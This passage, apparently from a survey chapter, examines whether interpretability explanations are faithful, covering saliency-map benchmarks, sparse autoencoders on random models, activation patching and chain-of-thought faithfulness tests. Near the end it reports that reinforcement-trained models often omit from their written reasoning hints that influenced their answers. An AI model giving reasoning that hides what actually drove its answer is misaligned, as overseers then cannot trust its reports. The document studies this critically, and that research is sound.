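| Occlusion | −1.27 bits | −0.56 bits |
| Reliance on the lesion | −0.34 | −0.24 |

The gap between maps remained significant only for occlusion, and most of that gap came from one network design. When the adjustment could differ between methods, the three gaps shrank to about −0.2 bits and none was significant. The removal scores also showed no significant gap after adjustment, so there is little sign that the maps themselves are less faithful in dense breasts. The gap in reliance remained, although its confidence interval came close to zero.

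The audit used one collection of digitized films in which radiologists had found every lesion, so it omits cancers that were completely hidden by dense tissue. The reliance test also depends on a fill value taken from the tissue around the lesion. Filling similar regions elsewhere corrects for a general reaction to artificial tissue, but some parts of a dense breast may be harder to fill convincingly than others.

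## Testing methods on networks whose evidence is known

A removal test on an ordinary classifier has no correct map to compare with, so the mammogram audit needed many controls. Some researchers therefore design images in which only certain pixels determine the label, train a network on them and check whether attribution methods mark those pixels. The BlockMNIST test works this way, using images that contain a digit and an irrelevant square. The approach assumes that the network learned to use the pixels the designer intended.

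In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe a network that did not use all the evidence its designer intended. They trained it on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the top left edge, and the other had a round shape in the centre and another at the lower right edge. The network labelled both pictures correctly, even with only the edge shapes visible. With only the centre shapes visible, its accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing. An accurate map would therefore mark only the edge shapes, and a test based on the designer's intentions would penalize it for missing the centre.

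Training on two pictures is an extreme case, since a larger and more varied dataset leaves fewer shortcuts. But perfect accuracy alone can't show which of the available evidence a network uses. Zhang and colleagues relate this problem to Breiman's "Rashomon effect", in which many models fit the same data equally well but rely on different information.

### A network built by hand

AttributionLab sets its networks' weights by hand. Its main network counts coloured pixels. Each picture has four patches, each a different colour, on a dark grey background, and the correct label is the colour with the most pixels. About half the pixels in each patch, chosen at random, have the background colour.

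The first layers recognize exact colours. For whole numbers, the expression

$$I_{>i}(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

is 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. It follows that $I_N(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(I_{>N-1}(x)-I_{>N}(x))$ is 1 only when $x$ equals $N$. To detect an orange with the red, green and blue values 255, 127 and 0, the network checks each value this way, adds the three results and subtracts 2. The total is positive only if all three match. Later layers count the matches for each colour, and the counts are the class scores.

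The correct map follows from this design. A pixel of the winning colour counts for the label, a pixel of any other patch colour counts against it, and a background pixel has no effect. If $a_j$ is a method's score for pixel $j$, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $g_j$ is the correct value, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$P=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|a_j|},\qquad R=\frac{\sum_j|a_jg_j|}{\sum_j|g_j|},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

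Precision $P$ falls when a map marks irrelevant pixels, and recall $R$ falls when it misses relevant ones. $F_1$ is high only if both are high.

| Method | Result on the colour-counting network |
|---|---|
| LIME | depends on the segmentation algorithm |
| Integrated gradients | much more precise with the true background as its reference |
| Occlusion | much more precise with the true background as its fill, but still imperfect |
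| Mask optimization | finds the evidence but has low precision |
| Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | find evidence for the label, never evidence against it |
| DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks | finds the right pixels but often gets the sign wrong |

The choice of reference made a large difference, even though the two candidates look almost the same. The background has a brightness of 20 out of 255 in each channel, while the usual reference is black (0). Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between the picture and the reference, so a black reference gives each background pixel a factor of 20 when it should be 0. Black also activates extra units that Zhang and colleagues added to the network. These units respond to any colour outside the training set and pass random signals to later layers, to imitate how trained networks behave on unfamiliar input.

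Nobody knows the right reference for a network trained on photographs, if there is one. Zhang and colleagues suggest finding a reference for each picture, perhaps with a generative model.

For mask optimization, Zhang and colleagues used the smooth masks of Fong and colleagues, with the area set to 10% of the picture. If the winning colour covers only 2% of a picture, a mask of that size can't have a precision above 0.2, wherever it is placed. Zhang and colleagues too attribute the low precision to a poor choice of area.

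### When an object outline wins

LIME gives every pixel in a superpixel the same score. On the colour-counting network, its results differed noticeably between the Quickshift and Felzenszwalb segmentation algorithms, and improved substantially with the Segment Anything Model, a large segmentation network that separates whole objects. Zhang and colleagues also tried this model with LIME on VGG-16 and a vision transformer, where the maps became less noisy and closer to human perception. They take this as a sign that the improvement extends to real networks, but those networks had no correct map for comparison, so the only evidence is how the maps look.

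The improvement on the colour-counting network is real, but the test was likely to produce it, because the network uses pixels from all over each patch and a segment that fits the patch therefore also fits the evidence. An invented example shows what happens when the network uses something else. A picture 200 pixels square contains a square object 30 pixels wide. One segmentation follows the object's outline exactly. The other is a grid of 10 by 10 cells, whose lines run 5 pixels inside the object's edges. LIME is assumed to give each segment a coefficient proportional to the number of its pixels that the network counts.

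| The network counts | $F_1$ with the object outline | $F_1$ with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| every pixel of the object | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| a random half of the object's pixels | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| one corner of the object, 10 by 10 pixels | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| a 10 by 10 mark on the background, split evenly across four cells | 0.01 | 0.40 |

In the second row, which resembles AttributionLab, even a perfect outline scores only 0.67 because half the pixels it marks have no effect on the network. The grid scores higher than the outline in the last two rows, although its scores are still low. As with the watermark in the dog-shaped patch, the outline map of the corner-counting network would look convincing, even though 89% of the pixels it marks are irrelevant.

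Zhang and colleagues conclude that LIME needs prior knowledge of which pixels belong together, and this fits all four rows. Their experiment doesn't show that object outlines are the right choice for a classifier whose evidence is unknown.

### Checking removal scores against the truth

Researchers can also use a network with a known correct map to test the removal scores. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by $F_1$ and again by insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N hides random sets of pixels and correlates the change in output with the sum of their map values. They ranked the methods for the network that reacts to unseen colours and for a version without that reaction, then measured how well the rankings agreed.

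The table gives the published rank correlations. The figures in brackets were calculated from the rankings printed in the paper, using the standard formula $1-6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, 8.

| Removal score | Network reacts to unseen colours | Network does not react |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 (−0.36) | 0.42 (0.76) |
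| Deletion | 0.47 (−0.19) | 0.61 (0.67) |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 (0.02) | 0.81 (0.43) |

The published figures don't match the printed rankings, and the two columns appear to use different versions of the correct map, one with only the evidence for the label and the other with all the evidence. But in both sets of figures, every removal score agrees less with the truth when the network reacts to unseen colours, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. With only eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the difference between 0.02 and 0.42 is weak evidence by itself.

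Agreement was much higher on a second hand-built network, which counts white pixels and outputs the remainder after division by 30. Insertion had a correlation of 0.94 with the truth and deletion 0.98. But the researchers had adapted the scores for this task by removing one pixel at a time, using the true background as the fill, and counting a step as correct if the output changed. The output changes exactly when the pixel was white, so the adapted scores count correct pixels almost directly, and high agreement was nearly guaranteed.

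### Checking what a trained network learned

When a network's weights are set by hand, we know for certain what evidence it relies on, but the network is unlike the ones people use. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, instead trained their networks and then checked what the networks had learned. Their benchmark, SMERF, uses 64-by-64-pixel images that may contain the letter A or B, a large box and a small box, in any combination. They call the 12 possible combinations buckets.

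They labelled the buckets by seven rules. Under one simple rule, the label is 1 if the large box is present. Under one complex rule, the label depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter if the small box is absent. After training, accuracy on new pictures was between 0.90 and 1.00 in every bucket. Some buckets differ by a single object, so a network that gets them all right must respond to that object when the rule requires it and ignore it otherwise.

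This check is much stronger than overall accuracy, but it works at the level of whole objects. The boxes differ only in size, so a network might recognize the large one by a long edge without using its interior. SMERF allows for this by measuring the share of the map's total value that falls anywhere inside the relevant objects. A method succeeds if this share is above 0.5.

With simple rules, every method averaged above 0.5 except gradients, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. Adding irrelevant objects to a picture lowered the scores, even though the rule stayed the same. With complex rules, only one LRP variant succeeded in every bucket, and only on one rule. Integrated gradients was among the best methods, yet it marked essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network followed.

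Part of Grad-CAM's decline on the complex rules may come from the network's design. The networks for simple rules had three convolutional layers that each halved the width of the picture, and those for complex rules had four. If Grad-CAM used the last layer, each cell of its map covered about 64 pixels in the networks for simple rules and about 256 in those for complex rules. The large box covers 100 pixels, so a map that marked only the cell containing the whole box would put just 39% of its value on the box, and fail. This can't be the whole explanation, because methods without a coarse grid also declined, and Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with AlexNet and VGG-16.

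When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst result fell far below 0.5, even for simple rules. They therefore regard a method's performance on SMERF as a rough upper bound on its performance in practice.

### Photographs that cannot influence each other

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) used real photographs and ordinary trained networks with some of the connections cut. They arranged four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, ran each through the network separately and gave each its own output. If a greyhound is in the top left, the other three photographs can't affect the greyhound score, so any evidence a heatmap marks in them is wrong. They put another picture of the same class in the bottom right to catch methods that mark a class wherever it appears.

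The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph. An even spread would score 25%. Backpropagation methods scored nearly perfectly because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well, since covering a disconnected photograph does not change the output. Grad-CAM marked both pictures of the repeated class because it averages gradients, which HiResCAM avoids. RISE did poorly because it credits pixels that its random masks happen to leave visible along with the greyhound.

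Gradient methods gave very different results in an ordinary grid, where the network processes all four photographs together. The methods' positive scores were almost as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. Rao and colleagues then blurred the integrated-gradients maps with a filter up to 257 pixels wide, wider than the 224-pixel photographs. The blurred maps picked out the correct photograph better than Grad-CAM did. On VGG11, blurring also raised the correlation between the two methods' localization scores from 0.34 to 0.80.

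Blurring sums positive and negative scores over a large area, which cancels much of the noise. The blurred map can therefore indicate which photograph supplied the evidence, but it shows little about which part of the photograph did. The effect also depends on the network, since blurring improved gradient × input maps on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalization, a step that recentres the signals between layers.

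Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the disconnected grid can't test whether a map highlights the right part of the correct photograph. A map that highlights the greyhound and one that highlights the wall behind it would both get a perfect score.

### Faults the user does not suspect

In these experiments, the researchers know where the network's evidence is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can reveal a fault that the user has no reason to suspect. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a signal in the pictures of one class: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background.

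To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the planted class. They treated a network as faulty if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class. They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to compare gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated-gradients and guided-backpropagation maps in three ways.

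| Question | Maps compared |
|---|---|
| Can the map confirm a suspected signal? | Faulty network's map of a picture with the signal, and a mask of the signal |
| Would the map alert a user who suspects nothing? | Faulty and normal networks' maps of pictures without the signal |
| Does the map give false alarms? | Faulty and normal networks' maps of pictures with the signal |

The maps could confirm that a network relied on a tag or stripes, but they were less effective for the blurred background. They also tended to mark the signal even when the network did not rely on it. When the pictures did not contain the signal, none of the methods could reliably identify the faulty network.

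That last result doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful, though it is bad news for users. A network that relies on a tag has to use something else when there is no tag, perhaps the same bones that a normal network uses. If so, faithful maps of the two networks would look alike. A low SSIM would not have settled whether the maps were faithful either, because Binder and colleagues showed that noise alone can produce one.

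Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study in which 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Each person saw SmoothGrad maps, one of two other kinds of explanation, or predictions alone. One of these other kinds, TCAV, measures whether a network responds to a concept that the user names. No explanation was effective at revealing planted signals to participants who had not been warned about them. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only when the signals were visible.

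The researchers advise users who suspect a specific signal to make maps of pictures that contain it, for the class it is associated with. A user who suspects a watermark should therefore look at the map for "greyhound" on pictures of watermarked greyhounds. But the user could also paste the watermark onto other dogs and see whether the label changes, which is how the researchers confirmed the fault.

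*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. It proposes scoring different types of explanation on the same scale, based on how they differ between networks with and without the fault. However, a person might not notice a measurable difference, especially if they have only the faulty network to look at.

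### What a simple network can prove

The obvious objection to all these tests is that a network that counts colours or looks for boxes may not resemble a classifier trained on millions of photographs. The usual reply is that one clear failure on a simple network is enough to disprove the claim that a method is faithful for any network. A pass doesn't show that the method is faithful on other networks, because the simple network may lack whatever would have made the method fail.

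The reply is sound, but a method's failure on one network suggests it will fail on another only if both networks share the cause. Grad-CAM marks the second greyhound because it averages gradients, so the same problem can arise in any network where the gradient varies across the grid. With a black reference, integrated gradients lost precision on the colour counter partly because the designers had made the network react unpredictably to black, so a network that reacts predictably to black might not have that problem.

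The verdict on a method can also change with the test.

| Method | Colour counter | SMERF, simple rules | Disconnected grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | finds most of the evidence for the label | below 0.5 on average | nearly perfect |
| Integrated gradients | much more precise with the true background | above 0.5 on average | nearly perfect |
| Grad-CAM | finds most of it, but blurred | above 0.5 on average | marks both copies of a class |

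Guided backpropagation scores almost perfectly on the disconnected grid, although it gives nearly the same map for every class in a single photograph. The grid test can't reveal this fault because each photograph has its own output, and any method that leaves disconnected pixels blank will pass.

An engineer can make the test more relevant by planting evidence in a copy of the real classifier. For the greyhound classifier, the engineer would add a watermark to the greyhound pictures, retrain the copy and confirm that pasting the watermark onto other dogs changes their labels. If a method's maps of the watermarked pictures then mark only the dog, the engineer has good reason to distrust its maps of the original classifier, which has the same design and uses the same kind of photographs. If the maps mark the watermark, the method can find a small, visible mark in a known place, but it might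 still miss a blurred background or a rule that combines several objects.

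## What this means for interpretability claims about advanced models

The classifiers in the previous sections return one label per picture. A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a vision-language model does the same in response to a picture and a question. Researchers explain these models with heatmaps, but also by labeling features inside the network, intervening on its internal activity, and reading the reasoning that the model writes out. These explanations are all easy to read, so the question about the greyhound map applies to them too. How often would an explanation look this good if it did not reflect the model?

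### Heatmaps of vision-language models

An attribution method for a vision-language model has to score image patches and words on one scale. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that existing methods rank relevant patches below answer options and punctuation, partly because a patch can influence the answer through words the model writes before answering. In one example, a police officer's cap affected the answer through words such as "badge". A method that counted only direct influence ranked the cap 164th of 176 patches.

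Their method adds up all the paths. If $W$ is a table of direct contributions from each token to each later one, the total over paths of every length is

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much longer paths count. Suppose a patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly, and 0.5 to each of four written words, each of which contributes 0.5 to the answer. With $\gamma=1$ the indirect paths add $4\times0.25=1$, ten times the direct contribution. In the police example, counting every path moved the cap up to 2nd place.

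Yuan and colleagues treat the cap's new rank as an improvement. Like localization scores, this assumes that the model relied on the cap, but it may not have relied on it much. Their stronger evidence comes from insertion and deletion scores on six benchmarks, where they report gains of 7.1% and 18.0% when patches and words are ranked together. Part of that gain may come from the design, because the method rescales patch scores by how far the response's probability falls when all the patches or all the words are hidden, and the test measures much the same thing. However, the rescaling can't change how the patches rank against each other, and the method also led when only patches were removed. On one benchmark, MMStar, it scored 0.600 on insertion against 0.563 for the runner-up, and 0.352 on deletion against 0.384. Both scores still depend on how the model reacts to a damaged input, as they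 do for photographs.

### Features found in random language models

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to label. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. It takes the model's internal activity at one layer, a list of numbers $x$, and rebuilds it from a large dictionary of directions:

$$x\approx\sum_j z_j\,d_j.$$

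Each direction $d_j$ is a candidate feature, $z_j$ is its strength, and nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label for it, such as "legal terminology". Researchers score the label by asking a language model to use it to predict where the feature is active in other passages.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the randomization test to this procedure. They took language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, and trained new autoencoders on the random models. One version also randomized the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input, and another kept the trained ones. As a control,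 they fed a trained model a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent representation.

In many settings, the labels for the random models scored about as well as the labels for the trained models, while the control scored near chance. Most of the reconstruction measures followed the same pattern. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models.

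A random model can get good scores because it still receives real text. If the token "nature" always enters as the same vector, random layers scramble it in much the same way each time, so the autoencoder can find a direction that is active on "nature" and almost nowhere else. The label "the word nature" then predicts the feature's activity almost perfectly, although the model has learned nothing. The control's labels fail because the control removes this regularity.

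Commenters in the discussion thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argued against the more alarming readings of the result. One noted that all three features sampled for the random models in an appendix were single-token features, the easiest kind to label. Another quoted Anthropic's 2023 control on a one-layer model with random weights. It produced many single-token features, such as "span" and "file", and the researchers could not make much sense of the others. They concluded that training creates richer structure than the text alone contains. A third offered to bet that features from random models are much worse, and blamed the result on how researchers evaluate autoencoders.

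Heap and colleagues had evidence of such a difference. They measured how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the activity that falls on token $t$. A feature that responds only to "span" scores 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens scores 3. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy is not a measure of meaning, though, since the control fed with noise had consistently high entropy too. It is useful only together with a label score, because a feature that is both widely spread and predictable is harder to get from a random model.

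If the label score is about as high for a random model as for a trained one, a high score is hardly any evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They also say that a random model's features may be faithful, because a random network does preserve the identity of its tokens and the features may correctly reflect that. Yona and Greenfeld made a similar objection to the randomization tests for heatmaps.

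### Random parts inside the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model intact and put random numbers into the autoencoder to see how much of its success comes from the method.

The first experiment used artificial data whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each example combined about 20 of them on average. Some features occurred often and others very rarely. Four types of autoencoder each reconstructed 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were the most common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the total error, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the data well without learning it. This matters for anyone trying to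 find a dangerous behaviour that a model shows only occasionally.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, in three restricted versions. The first kept its dictionary of directions at random starting values. The second kept its encoder random, which largely fixes the text each feature responds to. The third, "soft-frozen", let each direction move only while its cosine similarity with its random start stayed at 0.8 or more. The table gives reconstruction scores for one autoencoder design and causal editing scores for another. The editing test swaps features to change one fact, such as moving Paris from France to Japan, and checks that other facts stay the same.

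| Autoencoder | Variation rebuilt | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Random encoder | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained autoencoders, but this holds mainly for the soft-frozen version, which still leaves a lot of room for learning. Each direction in that version must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction it has learned, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The strictly random versions did clearly worse in the table. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7, while the average score for full training was 0.90.

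The random versions came closest to the fully trained ones on a test that uses the single best feature to detect a concept, such as the language of a text. At one setting, random directions reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as full training, and a random encoder reached 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a verdict against autoencoders.

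### Sparsity and smoothness

The standard autoencoder and the mask methods described earlier have similar training objectives. The autoencoder minimizes

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|z_j|,$$

where $\hat x$ is the rebuilt activity. The first term depends on the model. The second is a sparsity penalty, which favours explanations with little total feature activity, and the experimenter sets its weight $\lambda$. As with total variation, the penalty can decide between two answers that fit the model equally well.

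Suppose a language model represents "dog" and "lead" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are active with strength 1 in a sentence about walking a dog. Using a separate feature for each gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "dog on a lead" feature, pointing halfway between them, reconstructs the same activity with a strength of $\sqrt2$ and a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. If the two often occur together, adding the combined feature to the dictionary reduces the penalty, even if the model processes dogs and leads separately. A person would find either version easy to understand.

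The comparison fails in two ways that favour sparsity. First, sparsity is part of a theory about how networks store information. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions because only a few are active at once. If that is right, preferring few active features helps to find the true ones. In artificial data built this way, Heap and colleagues found a range of penalty weights at which the autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly. In an easier version of Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, where all features were equally common, one autoencoder design recovered 99.9% of them. Mask methods have no comparable theory to explain why a classifier's evidence should form smooth blobs.

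Sparsity also doesn't make a feature meaningful to people the way a smoothness penalty makes a map look tidy, since a feature could be active on a small, arbitrary set of tokens. But a sparse solution doesn't prove that the theory is right. When Heap and colleagues passed dense random input through a small untrained network, they could rebuild the output with few active features almost as easily as when the input had a sparse structure. Some of the sparsity an autoencoder finds may therefore come from the network's architecture.

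### Meanings that change with the examples

Researchers usually label a neuron or feature by reading the passages that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) found that the label can depend on where the passages come from. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to those that began with a date and described a historical event, and in novels, to characters taking objects from a pocket, coat or briefcase.

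To measure how common this is, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from the top of a ranking or was drawn at random. The blinded protocol for heatmaps includes the same precaution.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Most active for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Most active for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
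| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% |

A random direction mixes all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, yet it looked as meaningful as a neuron. The patterns were real, since random sentences rarely had one. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute them to BERT placing similar sentences near each other, so that the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one collection to the next.

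Some directions in BERT have a consistent meaning across collections of text, but a label based on one collection will often fail on another. In the novels, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activity rose for 27.0% of the combinations of neuron and word tested. The figure was 22.7% for one set of Wikipedia passages. The word trended the same way in both collections for 5.9% of combinations, compared with about 3.1% expected if the two sets of trends were unrelated.

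*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) replies that some neurons are less prone to this problem. It uses a mixed collection of text to study neurons that each raise the probability of one particular next token, and these neurons should behave alike in any context. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activity in only one kind of text.

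### Interventions that open an unused path

Experiments that remove or swap part of a model's activity can also mislead, although they seem safer than reading examples because they measure the effect on the model's output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed this for activation patching, in which researchers take part of the internal activity from one input, insert it while the model processes another, and see whether the output changes accordingly. A patch can produce the expected change by activating a "dormant parallel pathway" that the model was not using.

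A small invented model with three internal numbers, $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$, illustrates this. Its output is $h_3+2h_2$. The numbers are $(1,0,1)$ for a plural subject and $(-1,0,-1)$ for a singular one. $h_1$ tracks whether the subject is singular or plural, but the output doesn't depend on it. Changing $h_2$ would change the output, but $h_2$ is always 0 in normal use, so only $h_3$ affects the output there.

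A researcher suspects that the direction $(1,1,0)$ stores whether the subject is plural. Replacing the plural sentence's component in that direction with the singular sentence's changes $(1,0,1)$ to $(0,-1,1)$. The output drops from 1 to −1, the value for a singular subject, which seems to confirm the hypothesis. But patching either the first or the second number alone doesn't change the output. The patch worked because it used a difference in the first number, which doesn't affect the output, to set $h_2$ to −1, a value that never occurs in practice.

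Researchers can expose the mistake by testing the parts separately and checking whether the patched values ever occur on real input. The second check is like asking whether a blacked-out photograph still resembles anything in the training set. Deleting the direction would not expose the mistake, because that also lowers the output, from 1 to 0.

Makelov and colleagues stress that patching can still be a suitable method, and they discuss what further evidence is needed to support a claim about a direction. The seriousness of the problem also depends on what the direction is used for. Someone who only wants to steer the model could use $(1,1,0)$ because it does control the output, but someone who wants to monitor how the model normally represents plurals would need to look elsewhere.

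### Testing explanations as statistical claims

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis reported activity related to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance hits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a worse version of the same problem. To demonstrate this, it analyses the activity of a BERT model with random weights on 300 film reviews. Several components appear to be significantly related to whether a review is positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activity does better than chance.

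A correction for multiple tests would remove the first of these results but not the second, because a random network preserves information about its input. The paper therefore proposes comparing every finding with the result of the same analysis on a suitable random model. Suppose a classifier that reads sentiment from a trained model's activity is right 70% of the time, which is 20 percentage points better than guessing. If the same procedure reaches 66% on a random model, only 4 of those points can be due to what the model learned.

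The comparison can take little compute. If researchers analyse $B$ random versions and none does as well as the trained model, the p-value is $1/(B+1)$, so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. They can also randomize one block of layers, rotate the activity at one layer, or use a partly trained copy, depending on what they want to test.

The second proposal concerns what counts as an explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats one as a simple model that predicts the answers to questions about a complicated one. If $q$ is a question, $q(\mathfrak C)$ the system's real answer and $S_e(q)$ the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, the expected error is

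$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb E_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak C),S_e(q))\big],$$

where $\mu$ says how often each question comes up and $D$ measures the size of a mistake. For a heatmap, a question could be "how far does the class probability fall if this region disappears?" Researchers would have to state which questions their explanation is meant to answer and how large its errors are.

According to the paper, the deepest problem arises when several incompatible explanations have the same error. For example, a model might give the right answer if either of two internal paths is working. Disabling one path at a time would never change the output, so an explanation in which both paths matter and one in which neither does would predict the results equally well. Disabling both paths at once would distinguish the two explanations, but better statistics on the original experiments would not. Where such a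 question can't be settled, the paper recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit.

This is sound advice, but researchers still choose the questions, and a convenient choice can favour a particular explanation. The paper acknowledges this and recommends only that researchers state their choice. Choosing a suitable random model also takes judgement, as the replies to Heap and colleagues show.

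### Fluent reasoning as a clean map

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers can follow it without special training, and it usually sounds like a sensible way to reach the answer. It is plausible in the same way as a heatmap that neatly covers the dog. Like the text generator in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, the model learned from what people wrote, so sounding sensible is weak evidence that its chain of thought is faithful.

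*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests such explanations by changing the picture. An image editor removes one object, and eight vision-language models answer a question about the original and the edited picture. For each pair, the test records whether either explanation mentions the object and how far the probabilities $p_k$ of the possible answers moved:

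$$\text{shift}=\tfrac12\sum_k|p_k^{\text{original}}-p_k^{\text{edited}}|.$$

If the probabilities of three answers go from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the shift is 0.3. The main score is the correlation between the size of the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. A model that mentions every object regardless of the shift gets no credit.

The explanations did not reliably match the evidence. Some left out an object whose removal changed the probabilities a lot, and others mentioned an object whose removal hardly changed them. Explanations that a model wrote after its answer matched these changes better than reasoning it wrote beforehand, which goes against the intuition that reasoning written first must have produced the answer.

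A simpler score, which counts a failure only if the answer changes and the explanation omits the object, was often close to its maximum. Suppose the answer changes in 50 of 1,000 pairs, and the explanation omits the object in 30 of those 50. The simpler score is $1-30/1000=0.97$, although the explanation named the object in only 40% of the pairs where the answer changed. The paper therefore also reports this percentage.

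It handles the fill-value problem with a sham edit, in which the same software processes the picture without removing anything. Real removals moved the probabilities more than sham edits did. People also checked samples of the data. In one sample of 141, the edit and its description were correct in 87.9% of cases, and the automatic check for mentions was right in 92.2%. These errors would tend to weaken the measured correlation.

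The test would be stronger with a control that uses explanations written by a person or a different model. These might also have a positive correlation, because an object that is relevant to the question will usually have a larger effect on the answer, and any sensible writer would be more likely to mention it. Only correlation above this baseline would show that a model's explanation contains information about that particular model.

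In other tests, researchers edit the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match, or add a hint to the prompt and check whether the reasoning mentions it. The paper on counterfactual tests describes work by Chen and colleagues (2025) that used hints such as a professor's opinion about the answer. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, were often less likely to mention such a hint, although they looked more faithful on other measures.

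Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that tests that alter the input suit language models at all. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also predict a review's sentiment without any of the emotional words, by relying on general knowledge. Edited inputs may also contain traces that the model can exploit.

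These are good reasons for repeated runs and sham edits, but they don't rule out the tests. Researchers can measure random variation by running the same input several times. The sentiment example is harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that an unchanged prediction can indicate an unfaithful explanation, but the removed words may also have been one of two reasons that were each enough to produce the prediction, like the two paths in the earlier example.

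Herrewijnen and colleagues hold that a model's explanations of itself are highly plausible and questionably faithful but can still be useful. They cite studies in which people found such explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. They suggest that a medical model set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check the evidence against the patient's records. Such an explanation is an argument about the patient, and it can be a good one even if the model reached its answer in some other way. But they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That warning is much more important when the explanation is used to audit the model, because there may then be nothing like a patient's records to check it against.

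### Readable explanations as a source of hypotheses

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because such work aims to find hypotheses, not test them. A readable explanation can supply a hypothesis, as it did with the snow behind the wolves. Once the map had highlighted the snow, anyone could remove it and see whether the label changed. If the map had been unfaithful, the only harm would have been time lost on a false lead.

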